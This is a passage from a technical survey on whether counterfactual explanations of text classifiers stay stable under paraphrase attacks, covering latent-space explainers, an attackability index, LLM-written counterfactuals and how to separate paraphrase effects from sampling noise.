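where $d$ counts inserted, deleted and replaced words. If the way back takes five words instead of two, the inconsistency is 3, and the explainer has certainly missed a smaller edit. A score of 0 does not prove that it found the smallest one.

They fed the edited text back in for ten rounds, using 500 IMDB reviews and a set of newsgroup posts. In their opening example, MiCE changes "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", then adds a stray space when changing it back, and the errors grow with further rounds. The test exposes explainers that overlook nearby counterfactuals, which is one cause of instability. It does not measure input robustness, because the text fed back in is meant to have a different meaning and label.

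Filandrianos and colleagues also examined how many texts such a comparison needs. With more than 200 texts, their results stabilized and the differences between explainers were statistically significant. El Zini and Awad's sample of 300 is therefore not obviously too small, although the two studies measure different things.

Old software may be one reason for the lack of replications. Benoit Cea found that existing implementations of such explainers depend on unmaintained libraries, and argues that this has limited follow-up work. Cea's thesis includes a version of MiCE rewritten with current libraries, which should make the MiCE half of the experiment easier to repeat.

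## Does searching in a latent space make an explainer more robust?

El Zini and Awad conclude that their attack demonstrates the role of latent representations in robustness. Their experiment could not test latent search, because neither Polyjuice nor MiCE searches a latent space. But both encode text as vectors, so the weaker claim that a good encoding can keep small changes in wording from affecting the explanation might still be true. Research on encoders, tabular data and images gives some reason to expect a benefit, but also shows that latent search does not guarantee one.

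### The case for latent search

"Slow" and "sluggish" occur in similar contexts, so an encoder trained on enough text should give similar vectors to two reviews that differ only in this word. An explainer that searches from those vectors would start in nearly the same place for both reviews. An explainer that edits words directly lacks this advantage because it treats the two as different words.

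The second argument is that the decoder, the network that turns a vector back into text, tends to produce realistic text even when the search is poor, because it learned from real text. This makes it harder for the search to reach strange strings of words that happen to flip the classifier's decision, which should leave fewer counterfactuals for the explainer to switch between.

A decoder can still fail. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* ran Polyjuice, which uses GPT-2 to generate fluent text, and found that some outputs contained markers for blanks it should have filled. The evidence from tabular data is also mixed. In Artelt and colleagues' experiments, counterfactuals were more stable when they were required to be plausible, but the realism term in the prototypes method gave no visible protection against Slack and colleagues' attack.

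### Do paraphrases lie close together?

The argument about encoders works better for single synonyms than for whole paraphrases. *LAG-XAI* (2026) measured an average angle of 44.16 degrees between the vectors of texts and their paraphrases in SBERT, a widely used sentence encoder. That is a cosine similarity of about 0.72. Morris and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.98 for human approval, which corresponds to about 11 degrees, though the data and possibly the encoders differ.

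One reason is that encoders respond to shared words as well as to shared meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined software that accepts a text if its vector is similar enough to that of a reference text. In all 180 cases of a first comparison, reversing a text's meaning moved its vector less than restating it did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the restatements replaced them. When the study balanced word overlap between the two, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

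Whole-sentence paraphrase may therefore be a better way to attack a latent explainer than synonym substitution. Changing "The service was slow" to "The service was sluggish" replaces one word, while changing it to "We waited forever for our food" replaces all of them. In the latent space, the paraphrase may even be farther from the original than the counterfactual "The service was quick". The attacker would then have moved the start of the search farther than the explainer needed to move to change the decision.

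Better training might not solve this completely. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) derives a trade-off for networks that encode images and captions. An encoder should place paraphrases close together but also separate "a red car and a blue dog" from "a blue car and a red dog", which contain the same words. If both captions lie within an angle $\theta$ of a neutral one that mentions a car, a dog, red and blue without pairing them, they can be at most $2\theta$ apart. The closer an encoder places loosely equivalent texts, the less it can separate texts that differ by a small but important edit. Counterfactuals usually differ from their inputs by such an edit.

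### Other explanations for Polyjuice's lead

El Zini and Awad compared two complete systems, and at least three of the many differences between them could have produced Polyjuice's better results.

Polyjuice generates text without using the classifier, while MiCE uses the classifier throughout its search. A synonym that shifts the classifier's scores can therefore affect MiCE in more ways than Polyjuice, whatever kind of representation either explainer uses.

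MiCE's use of gradients to choose which words to blank out is a particular weakness, although El Zini and Awad call it a non-gradient method. Ranking words by gradient is itself a word-importance explanation, the kind that Ivankay and colleagues' attack changed without changing the decision. The same attack could make MiCE blank out different words. Nobody has tested this on MiCE, but it would explain the difference between the two explainers even if latent space played no part.

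The third difference is in the measurement. El Zini and Awad measured distances with GPT-2 vectors, and Polyjuice is a fine-tuned GPT-2, while MiCE writes with T5. Two reviews that are close in GPT-2's encoding are probably also close in Polyjuice's, but they may not be close in T5's or the classifier's. A plot that groups pairs of reviews by GPT-2 similarity could therefore make Polyjuice look steadier than it would with another encoder. The size of this effect is unknown because El Zini and Awad did not repeat the measurement with an unrelated encoder.

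### Encode, search, decode

A latent explainer works in three steps. The encoder $E$ turns the text into a vector, the search $S$ moves the vector until the decision changes, and the decoder $D$ turns the result back into text, so $A(x)=D(S(E(x)))$. Suppose that each step has a bounded stretch factor, meaning a limit on how much it can multiply the distance between two inputs. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant.) The product of the three factors then limits the change in the explanation:

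$$d(A(x),A(x'))\;\le\;L_D\,L_S\,L_E\;d(x,x').$$

The stability ratio can be at most 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 if the encoder halves distances, the search leaves them unchanged, and the decoder multiplies them by four. This bound would guarantee input robustness.

The guarantee fails because a tiny shift in a vector midway between two parts of the decision boundary can send the search in the opposite direction, as it did for applicants on the line between 0 and 10. $L_S$ then has no finite value, so its product with $L_E$ isn't finite either, even when $L_E$ is small. For text, the decoder's output can also change abruptly, because the decoder has to choose whole words. A slight movement of the vector may leave the sentence unchanged or replace "quick" with "generous".

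A small $L_E$ may not be an improvement. Dividing every latent vector by ten also divides $L_E$ by ten, but the decoder must then multiply by ten to recover the same texts, so the explainer is no more robust. The encoder helps only if it shrinks changes in wording much more than changes in meaning. Suppose a synonym shifts the starting point by 0.2 in a refused region 10 units wide. As on the line, the shift can redirect inputs in a band that covers 4 percent of the region. If a better encoder reduces the shift to 0.02 and leaves the region's width the same, the band shrinks to 0.4 percent. Fewer inputs are then vulnerable, but their counterfactuals still jump as far as before.

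A weaker bound, similar to Artelt and colleagues', holds however the search behaves. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the distances that the search moves the two vectors, and let $\delta$ be the distance between their starting points. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(A(x),A(x'))\;\le\;L_D\,(r+r'+\delta).$$

With $L_D=2$, $r=r'=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the counterfactuals can be at most 2.02 apart. Nearly all of this limit comes from the distance the search travels, so using even closer synonyms would barely lower it. As with explainers that edit words, only smaller edits would lower it much.

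### Close in one encoding, far apart in another

The encoder's stretch factor also depends on how we measure the distance between the original texts. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses attacks on a classifier that involve two encoders. The attacker uses one, the proxy, to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and the classifier uses the other, the target. The attacker looks for a paraphrase that moves the proxy's vector by at most a budget $\eta$ but moves the target's vector as far as possible.

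Text comes in whole words, so they approximate small paraphrases by a continuous vector $u$. For a small $u$, the target's vector moves by a squared distance of $u^\top A u$ and the proxy's by $u^\top B u$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from the derivatives of the two encoders. The attacker's best direction maximises the ratio

$$\lambda^*(x)=\max_{u\neq 0}\frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u},$$

which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the attackability index. Within the budget, the target's vector can move by $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$.

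Suppose we can paraphrase a sentence in only two directions, and a unit step in either moves the target's vector by 1. A unit step in the first direction also moves the proxy's vector by 1, but a unit step in the second moves it by only 0.1. The index is then $1/0.1^2=100$. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can take only a tenth of a step in the first direction but a whole step in the second, which moves the target's vector ten times as far.

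Moving the vector a long way does not necessarily change the decision, because it may move parallel to the decision boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore also calculate $\Sigma_w(x)$, the largest squared movement towards the boundary per unit of squared budget. If the vector starts at a distance $\gamma_w(x)$ from the boundary, the approximation predicts that the decision can flip once the budget exceeds

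$$Z_w(x)=\frac{\gamma_w(x)}{\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)}}.$$

They tested this on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial texts, and used a small sentence encoder called MiniLM as the proxy. They sampled 200 financial sentences whose sentiment all annotators agreed on, and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. For 185 of these, they could also use real paraphrases, with a median of 35 per sentence.

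In those paraphrases, $\lambda^*$ was typically about 30 times as large as $\Sigma_w$. Both are squared distances, so the target's vector could move about five times as far in its worst direction as towards the boundary. In a second version of the test, which blended words mathematically instead of generating sentences, the ratio was about 112, or 11 times in distance. Much of the disagreement between the encoders therefore had little effect on FinBERT's decision. That disagreement might still affect an explainer that starts its search from the displaced vector, but the experiment did not include one.

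Trying every available paraphrase flipped the decision for about 39 percent of the sentences, while the approximation predicted 97 percent. With only four paraphrases per sentence, the share was 11 percent. $Z_w$ was better at ranking sentences than at predicting the exact budget. If one picks a sentence that flipped within the median budget and one that did not, $Z_w$ correctly identifies the more vulnerable one about 91 percent of the time. Its rank correlation with the smallest budget that caused a flip was 0.58. (The paper describes this correlation as covering only sentences that flipped, but gives a sample of 184, which is hard to reconcile with 39 percent of 185.)

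The low success rate of small searches matters for El Zini and Awad's attack because it apparently did not search for harmful wordings at all. A paraphrase that flips the decision proves that the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed search shows only that the paraphrases it tried did not work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound for failed searches. If an attack fails on all 300 independent inputs tested, we can be 95 percent confident that the same procedure succeeds on at most 1 percent of such inputs. The bound does not apply to a better procedure. Trying paraphrases at random is also inefficient, because the number needed to cover all possibilities grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 32 dimensions, for example, covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{32}$ of them, or more than four billion.

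The index applies directly to the first step of a latent explainer, although the theory is local and these experiments used the proxy to decide which paraphrases kept the meaning. If we put the explainer's encoder in place of the target, $\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ is its local stretch factor $L_E$, as measured by the proxy. Synonyms can have almost the same vector in a good encoding such as MiniLM and still be far apart in the explainer's encoder.

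The same calculation makes the problem with El Zini and Awad's GPT-2 measurements more precise. If the proxy and the target are the same encoder, $A=B$ and $\lambda^*=1$, so the attacker has no disagreement to exploit. Polyjuice's encoder differs from ordinary GPT-2 but started as GPT-2, so using GPT-2 to measure how far the reviews moved is probably closer to this case for Polyjuice than for MiCE.

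### When latent search returns adversarial examples

Some of the clearest evidence on latent search comes from research that asks whether counterfactuals are realistic and meaningful, not whether they are stable. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared explainers with attacks on classifiers and derived limits on how far apart their results can be. In the simplest case, the classifier has a linear score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, and both methods must reach a score of 0. Wachter and colleagues' explainer, when it hits that score exactly, and an attack called DeepFool both add

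$$-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

to the input. With $w=(3,4)$ and $f(x)=-5$, both add $(0.6,\,0.8)$.

The result for latent methods does not require a linear classifier. C-CHVAE is an explainer for tabular data that encodes an applicant, samples vectors nearby and decodes them until the classifier's decision changes. The natural adversarial example attack searches for the nearest latent vector that decodes to a differently classified input. If the two use the same encoder and decoder and may change every feature, they are solving the same problem:

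$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(D(E(x)+\delta)\big)\neq h(x),$$

where $h$ is the classifier's decision. In practice their random searches may return different answers. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the answers lie at most $L_D(r_1+r_2)$ apart, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the search radii at which the two methods succeed. This is the weaker bound from the encode-search-decode argument with both searches starting at the same point.

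They tested these results on tabular data about income, bail and credit. For the income and bail data, they compared which features each method changed most. The average rank correlation between C-CHVAE and the natural attack was 0.90 to 1.00, depending on the data and classifier. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.86 between C-CHVAE and two gradient-based attacks that don't search a latent space. Searching a latent space made C-CHVAE more like the natural attack than the gradient-based ones, so latent search alone cannot separate useful advice from a change that merely fools the classifier.

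This problem is easier to see in images. Goldwasser and Hooker encode an image, then repeatedly move its vector a small step in the direction that raises the desired class's score fastest and decode the result, until the score reaches its target. Their objective has no penalty for distance. They used the method with a 64-dimensional latent space to explain why a classifier had classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. Over successive steps, the stroke at the top left grew longer until the image was classified as a 6.

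On celebrity faces, the same method sometimes failed before the search began. For three of the faces Goldwasser and Hooker show, encoding and decoding alone had altered the person's profile, eyes or hair. They state that the search stays among natural images only if the latent space represents those images well. They did not test whether similar images receive similar counterfactuals. Their search also uses hill climbing, so it can jump in the ways described above.

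*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures to how explainers measure distance in the latent space. A flat geometry treats steps of the same length as equally large everywhere. But the decoder is nonlinear, so one step might hardly alter a cat's fur while another of the same length distorts its face. A search that ignores this can leave the region of realistic images, or find a realistic image that fools the classifier without showing a meaningful change.

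Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), measures a small latent step $v$ by its effect on the features of a second network, which its developers trained to resist adversarial examples:

$$\|v\|_z^2=\sum_k w_k\,\big\|J_{h_k}J_D\,v\big\|^2.$$

Here $J_D v$ is the change in the decoded image, and multiplying by $J_{h_k}$ gives the resulting change in layer $k$ of the robust network. The weights $w_k$ keep large layers from dominating. PCG then works in two phases:

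1. Encode the input and a real image of the desired class, and find the path between them that is shortest by this measure.
2. Release the far end of the path and pull it towards the input while keeping it in the desired class.

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other explainers that search the same kind of latent space. The table gives their results for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Robust FID uses a robust network's features to compare the generated images with real ones, and lower values mean the generated images are more realistic.

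| Explainer | How it handles distance | Pixel distance from input | Distance in robust features | Robust FID | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Flat steps, with a penalty on pixel distance | 0.73 | 2.70 | 50.1 | 98% |
| VSGD | Flat steps, no distance penalty | 1.49 | 2.90 | 46.7 | 92% |
| RSGD | Steps adjusted for pixel changes | 1.32 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | Steps adjusted for the classifier's features | 1.45 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 94% |
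| PCG | Shortest path in robust features | 1.14 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 95% |

All five explainers search a latent space and nearly always change the decision, but the realism of their images differs greatly. REVISE minimises pixel distance and has the smallest of the five, yet it also has the worst robust FID. Ranking the explainers by pixel distance alone would therefore put the one with the least realistic images first.

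PCG likewise has an advantage on the measure closest to its own objective. Zaher and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the distances with networks that were not used in the search. PCG also had the smallest distance in the features of an ordinary network, but by a much narrower margin, at 0.53 against 0.65 to 1.60 for the other methods.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the new geometry. PCG starts from a real image of the desired class and optimises a whole path, while the other explainers move a single point. The starting image may matter a lot, because a change that barely affects the robust network's features would count as small by PCG's measure even if it fooled the classifier. A separate demonstration comes closer to isolating the geometry by comparing paths between images under four different measures. The path based on robust features changed smoothly, while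 the others showed distortions or abrupt transitions. This evidence is visual and, like the table, concerns realism. Zaher and colleagues varied the starting image of the desired class, but not the input whose decision they were explaining.

The classifier's robustness can also make counterfactuals more meaningful. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites earlier evidence that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the classifier resists adversarial examples. Jeanneret and colleagues likewise note that attacks on robust image classifiers produce changes that people can recognise. A test of a latent explainer on a robust classifier could therefore credit the explainer with an effect of the classifier's training.

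### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To test El Zini and Awad's claim, one would have to vary the search space separately from the classifier's role. This takes four explainers built from the same language model:

| | Classifier guides the search | Classifier only checks finished texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Search over words** | Hide the words with the largest gradients and fill the gaps, as MiCE does | Hide random words, fill the gaps and keep a text that changes the decision, much as Polyjuice can be used |
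| **Search over latent vectors** | Move the text's vector along the classifier's gradient and decode it, similar to GYC | Sample vectors around the text's vector, decode them and keep a text that changes the decision, as C-CHVAE does for tables |

Polyjuice and MiCE both belong in the top row because neither searches in a latent space, so comparing them cannot show the effect of latent search. The comparison can show something about the classifier's role, although the explainers' different language models and training data make that harder to isolate.

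All four explainers should use the same classifier, training texts and number of candidates. The language model needs an encoder and decoder that can reproduce the original reviews, or the latent explainers will start with errors the others do not have. The comparison should include only reviews for which all four explainers find valid counterfactuals with edits of similar size. Repeating the experiment with an adversarially trained classifier would show whether any benefit of latent search depends on the classifier.

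The attacker should search for harmful paraphrases separately for each explainer, with the same number of attempts. A paraphrase that changes one explainer's output may not affect another's, so a shared set of altered reviews would underestimate some weaknesses. Every paraphrase must leave the classifier's decision unchanged, and human readers should confirm that it keeps the meaning. The test also needs two baselines, one that replaces words with random synonyms and one that runs each explainer repeatedly on the unaltered review.

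Suppose the median stability ratios for word search were 3.0 with the classifier's guidance and 1.5 without it, and those for latent search were 2.8 and 1.4. Removing guidance would halve the ratio, while switching to latent search would lower it by only about 7 percent. If latent search instead lowered the ratio substantially both with and without guidance, El Zini and Awad's explanation would have good support. A reduction only with guidance would suggest that the latent space protects against misleading gradients. The highest ratios matter as well as the medians, because an attacker looks for rare jumps.

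The encoder that measures these distances should be unrelated to the language model and the classifier. Two good encoders can give different distances for the same paraphrase, so using at least two and checking that they rank the four explainers in the same order would be safer. Human readers could then compare the edits for a sample of reviews to see whether a large distance between two counterfactuals reflects different advice or only different wording.

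## Are counterfactuals written by large language models any steadier?

Polyjuice and MiCE both depend on a language model trained for the task. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a counterfactual on request without further training. Nobody has yet measured whether these counterfactuals change less when someone paraphrases the input. The main studies from 2025 and 2026 measure validity and edit size, not resistance to attack.

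### Explaining another classifier or itself

An LLM can explain the decisions of a separate target classifier. It receives a text and the classifier's decision, and writes an edited version that should change the decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did this for DistilBERT, a small text classifier. As with Polyjuice, someone then has to run the classifier on the edited text to check whether the counterfactual is valid.

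An LLM can also classify the text and then explain its own decision. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced this approach in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, where they asked a model to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible. Because the explainer and the target classifier are the same network, a synonym can affect the decision and the explanation together. When the two are separate, an attacker can look for a synonym that affects only the explaining LLM.

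To check a counterfactual that a model has written to explain its own decision, researchers give the edited text to the model in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that leaving the earlier answer and the request for a counterfactual in the conversation had a large effect on the new decision. In one example, a model correctly answered 16 to a maths problem and was then asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a new conversation.

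### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

The smallest edit that would change a model's decision about a text is usually unknown, because there are too many possible texts to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing small tables of data in words. In one task, seven LLMs decided whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked about all 1,600 combinations, so they knew exactly where each model's decision changed. The other tasks were to predict income from age and education, and heart disease from four medical and personal details.

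They then measured how much farther each valid counterfactual lay from the input than the nearest valid one did, on a scale where 1 is the full span of the data. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, those from OpenAI's o3 changed the model's own decision every time, but overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 percent of the counterfactuals were the nearest valid ones. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the valid counterfactuals were close to minimal, with an overshoot of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, but most counterfactuals no longer changed the decision. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent.

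An LLM could look stable under attack because its edits are too large or too small. When asked to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the data (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46 percent of cases. If it gives this answer for two slightly different houses, the stability ratio is 0, the best possible score. If it barely edits either house, the ratio is about 1, the same as for an explainer that returns its inputs unchanged. An attack test on LLMs therefore has to report validity and edit size alongside stability.

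Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own decision on the edited house. Instead, the texts often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. Instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

### Larger models and different instructions

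*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measured validity, the share of edits that change the model's decision, but called it "faithfulness". Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

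They also compared three ways of asking for a counterfactual. In the first, the model received the text and its earlier label. In the second, the original classification stayed in the conversation. In the third, the model had to name the decisive words before editing them. The table shows validity on film reviews for five of the models.

| Model | Text and label only | Earlier conversation kept | Decisive words named first |
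|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

Changing the instructions shifted validity by 17 percentage points for Llama 8B, and the best instructions for the larger Llama models were not the best for Qwen 72B. Kalyvas and colleagues write that naming the words first lowers validity, but it raised validity in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task compared with the first set of instructions. An attack test should keep the instructions fixed so that their effect isn't mixed with that of the paraphrase.

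The effect of model size is less clear in the earlier study. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but in their results table for one dataset, the larger Llama model has a validity of 90 percent and the smaller one 33 percent. Validity also varied greatly by task, and for most models it was below 10 percent on school maths problems.

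Kalyvas and colleagues also report that the edits stayed close to the original texts, measured by how much of the original remained. This does not contradict Mayne and colleagues, because an edit can leave most of a long review intact and still be much larger than necessary. The newest model in any of these three studies is o3, from 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

### The choice of judge

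Researchers sometimes use a model other than the target classifier to judge validity. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Five LLMs edited news articles, film reviews and sentence pairs, and 15 models judged whether the label had changed. Ninety people labelled a sample of the edits.

For news articles that Qwen2.5-7B had edited with one of the two methods, people found a changed label in 80 percent of cases, while the judge models' figures ranged from about 31 to 62 percent. On film reviews, people found a changed label in 62 percent of cases, but Qwen2.5-7B found one in about 86 percent when judging its own edits. (These figures assume that the printed differences are the human rate minus the judge's rate. The paper describes the opposite subtraction, which would put some rates above 100 percent.) Judges unrelated to the generator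 and not trained on the dataset agreed best with people, but even the best judge was off by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues studied edits meant to change a text's true label, for use as training data. A counterfactual explanation only has to change the target classifier's decision, so it should be checked against that classifier's output, even when the output is wrong. The study's result is still a reason for caution about attack tests that rely on an LLM to confirm that a paraphrase kept its meaning, since that is also a judgement about the text.

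### The same input, different answers

Like MiCE, an LLM usually samples tokens at random, so for the same restaurant review it might suggest quicker service in one run and larger portions in the next. As with LIME, if an attack test ignores this randomness, the changes it causes will be wrongly attributed to the paraphrase. An applicant who wants easier recourse may not need to paraphrase, because she can ask repeatedly and follow the easiest valid answer.

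Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Kalyvas and colleagues used temperature 0, at which the model is meant to pick the most probable word every time. This removes most of the noise, but the test then covers only one of the many answers that users might see at higher temperatures. Some noise may also remain. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) queried eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models at temperature 0 and asked for the three factors that most influenced each decision. For recommendations of financial advisers, the instability of the ranking across repeated queries was 0.929 when the models could name the factors in their own words, but 0.235 when they had to choose from a fixed list. Much of the apparent instability may therefore have come from different names for the same factor. Counterfactual texts could have the same problem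 if researchers compare their wording instead of the advice.

When an LLM explains itself, the decision can vary as well. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran one prompt through GPT-2 100 times and got texts with both positive and negative sentiment, so a single run could not show what a counterfactual had to change. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that even removing a comma can change an LLM's output. The problem may be smaller on simple tasks. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, at temperature 1, and the model's decisions were stable except in a narrow region around the decision boundary. An attack test could leave out inputs in that region without losing much, because the inputs most at risk of a large jump in the explanation lie far from the boundary.

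### Separating the paraphrase from the noise

The remedy is to run the explainer many times on both texts. Let $\bar d(x,x')$ be the average distance between a counterfactual for the original $x$ and one for the paraphrase $x'$. Let $\bar d(x,x)$ and $\bar d(x',x')$ be the average distances between different runs on the same text. The effect of the paraphrase is

$$\Delta=\bar d(x,x')-\tfrac12\big(\bar d(x,x)+\bar d(x',x')\big).$$

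With invented numbers, a test could go as follows:

1. Check that the paraphrase keeps the meaning and the decision. If the classifier is itself an LLM, run it repeatedly on both texts.
2. Run the explainer 20 times on each text with the same instructions and temperature. This gives 190 pairs of counterfactuals within each text and 400 pairs across the two.
3. Compare the averages. If runs on the same text differ by 0.30 and runs across the texts differ by 0.34, the paraphrase accounts for about 0.04.
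4. Shuffle the 40 counterfactuals into two random groups of 20 and recalculate $\Delta$, a thousand times. If only 30 of the shuffles give 0.04 or more, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
5. Repeat the test on many reviews, since 20 runs on one review reveal nothing about the others.

If the two texts are 0.05 apart, the correction lowers the stability ratio from 0.34/0.05 = 6.8, which looks like a serious failure, to 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

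The distance increased by 0.04, but the advice may have shifted by more. If each counterfactual were a single number and the runs followed a bell curve, the average would have to shift by about 0.2 to raise the distance from 0.30 to 0.34. Noise can therefore make a real effect look smaller, as well as produce an apparent effect where there is none.

An attacker who searches many paraphrases for a harmful one may find some that seem harmful only by chance. If 50 paraphrases have no effect and each has a 5 percent chance of passing step 4 by luck, two or three can be expected to pass. The tester should therefore rerun the explainer on the chosen paraphrase and measure the effect using only the new counterfactuals.

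Another option is to use the same random numbers for both texts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, does this by adding a random number to the model's score for each possible next word and picking the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the right distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The recorded numbers can be reused after the input changes, so any difference in the output comes from that change. But one extra word early in the output shifts all the later positions, so the random numbers may stop lining up between the two texts. The method also needs access to the model's scores.

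### A baseline with the same amount of editing

Correcting for sampling noise doesn't show whether a chosen paraphrase is especially harmful or any rewording would have done the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily researchers can confuse the two. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased one sentence.

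They argue that the baseline must change the text as much as the edit under study does. In their test with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent. They therefore had an LLM write paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point where possible. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on a set of clinical cases still showed a significant effect. In a separate analysis, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

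Yang and colleagues studied changes in decisions, but their baseline also suits an attack on the explainer. The attacker's chosen paraphrase takes the place of the gender swap, and the baseline is an ordinary paraphrase with the same share of changed tokens. To continue the invented example:

| Comparison | Average distance between counterfactuals |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same text | 0.30 |
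| Original and an ordinary paraphrase | 0.33 |
| Original and the attacker's paraphrase | 0.34 |

The attacker's paraphrase adds 0.04, but an ordinary paraphrase already adds 0.03, so the attacker's search contributed only 0.01. The 0.03 matters more for two customers who describe the same complaint differently.

Edits that change the same number of tokens can change the meaning by different amounts. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses an LLM to rate the strength of each change, and finds that more than half of the changes in existing tests of self-explanations are weak. An attack test should also include a strong change, such as a new complaint in the review, to check that the explainer responds when it should. As a check of this kind, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male.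 The answer changed in 87 percent of cases for the smaller of two Llama models and 96 percent for the larger.

### The nearest published attacks

A search found no paraphrase attack on LLM-written counterfactuals, whether they explained another classifier's decisions or the LLM's own. The closest test was by Mayne and colleagues, who tried 20 wordings of the request for a counterfactual and got similar validity and edit sizes each time. But they reworded the instruction, not the description of the house, and they compared averages, which could stay similar even if individual counterfactuals changed a great deal.

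*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests whether a model's self-reports stay the same when a tool's framing changes but its function does not. The models rated how aversive their situation was. After using the tool, Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55, and GPT-5.1's fell from 2.08 to 1.72. All four models tested failed. However, the new framing was not a paraphrase, because it gave the models different information, and the test measured ratings rather than counterfactuals.

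*RobustExplain* (2026) altered users' histories and compared the explanations that LLMs gave for recommendations. Robustness averaged about 0.50 and fell by only 1.7 percent between mild and severe alterations. Sampling noise could produce a similar pattern, because it does not depend on how much the history changed. Repeated runs on unaltered histories would show how much of the instability comes from sampling noise.

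*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) presents the closest match to the attack itself. Its attack targets models that process images and text together, making imperceptible changes to the input that alter the explanation but not the prediction. It works across several architectures and explanation methods, but it does not target counterfactual texts, where the attacker would have to change whole words that a reader can see.

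## Is a stable explanation a faithful one?

In the attacks described so far, a changed explanation counts as a fault in the explainer. That is fair only if there was no good reason for the change. Researchers disagree about this, partly because some want advice that treats people alike and others want an accurate account of the classifier.

### Why similar inputs should get similar explanations

In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) gives three reasons to worry when a slight change in the input alters an explanation. First, measurements are never exact, so if the input changes by less than the margin of error, the new explanation may reflect only that error. Second, we expect a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, especially when it gives them the same output, so a sharp change in the explanation suggests that it misdescribes the model. Third, similar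 events usually have similar explanations, so a sharp change also casts doubt on whether the explanation reflects any real pattern.

Whether this argument applies depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging a model's arithmetic may not care whether its explanations match the world. But an applicant who asks why a bank refused her will probably take the answer as a justification, and people expect justifications to rest on real patterns, such as the link between past and future repayment. Hancox-Li adds that giving only one explanation leaves out something important if a hundred others would have served as well. For example, Dong and Rudin compared almost equally accurate models of criminal reoffending and found that those that gave more weight to race gave less to criminal history. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes the related point that users may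 expect each prediction to have one explanation, so an explanation that changes easily makes them doubt all explanations.

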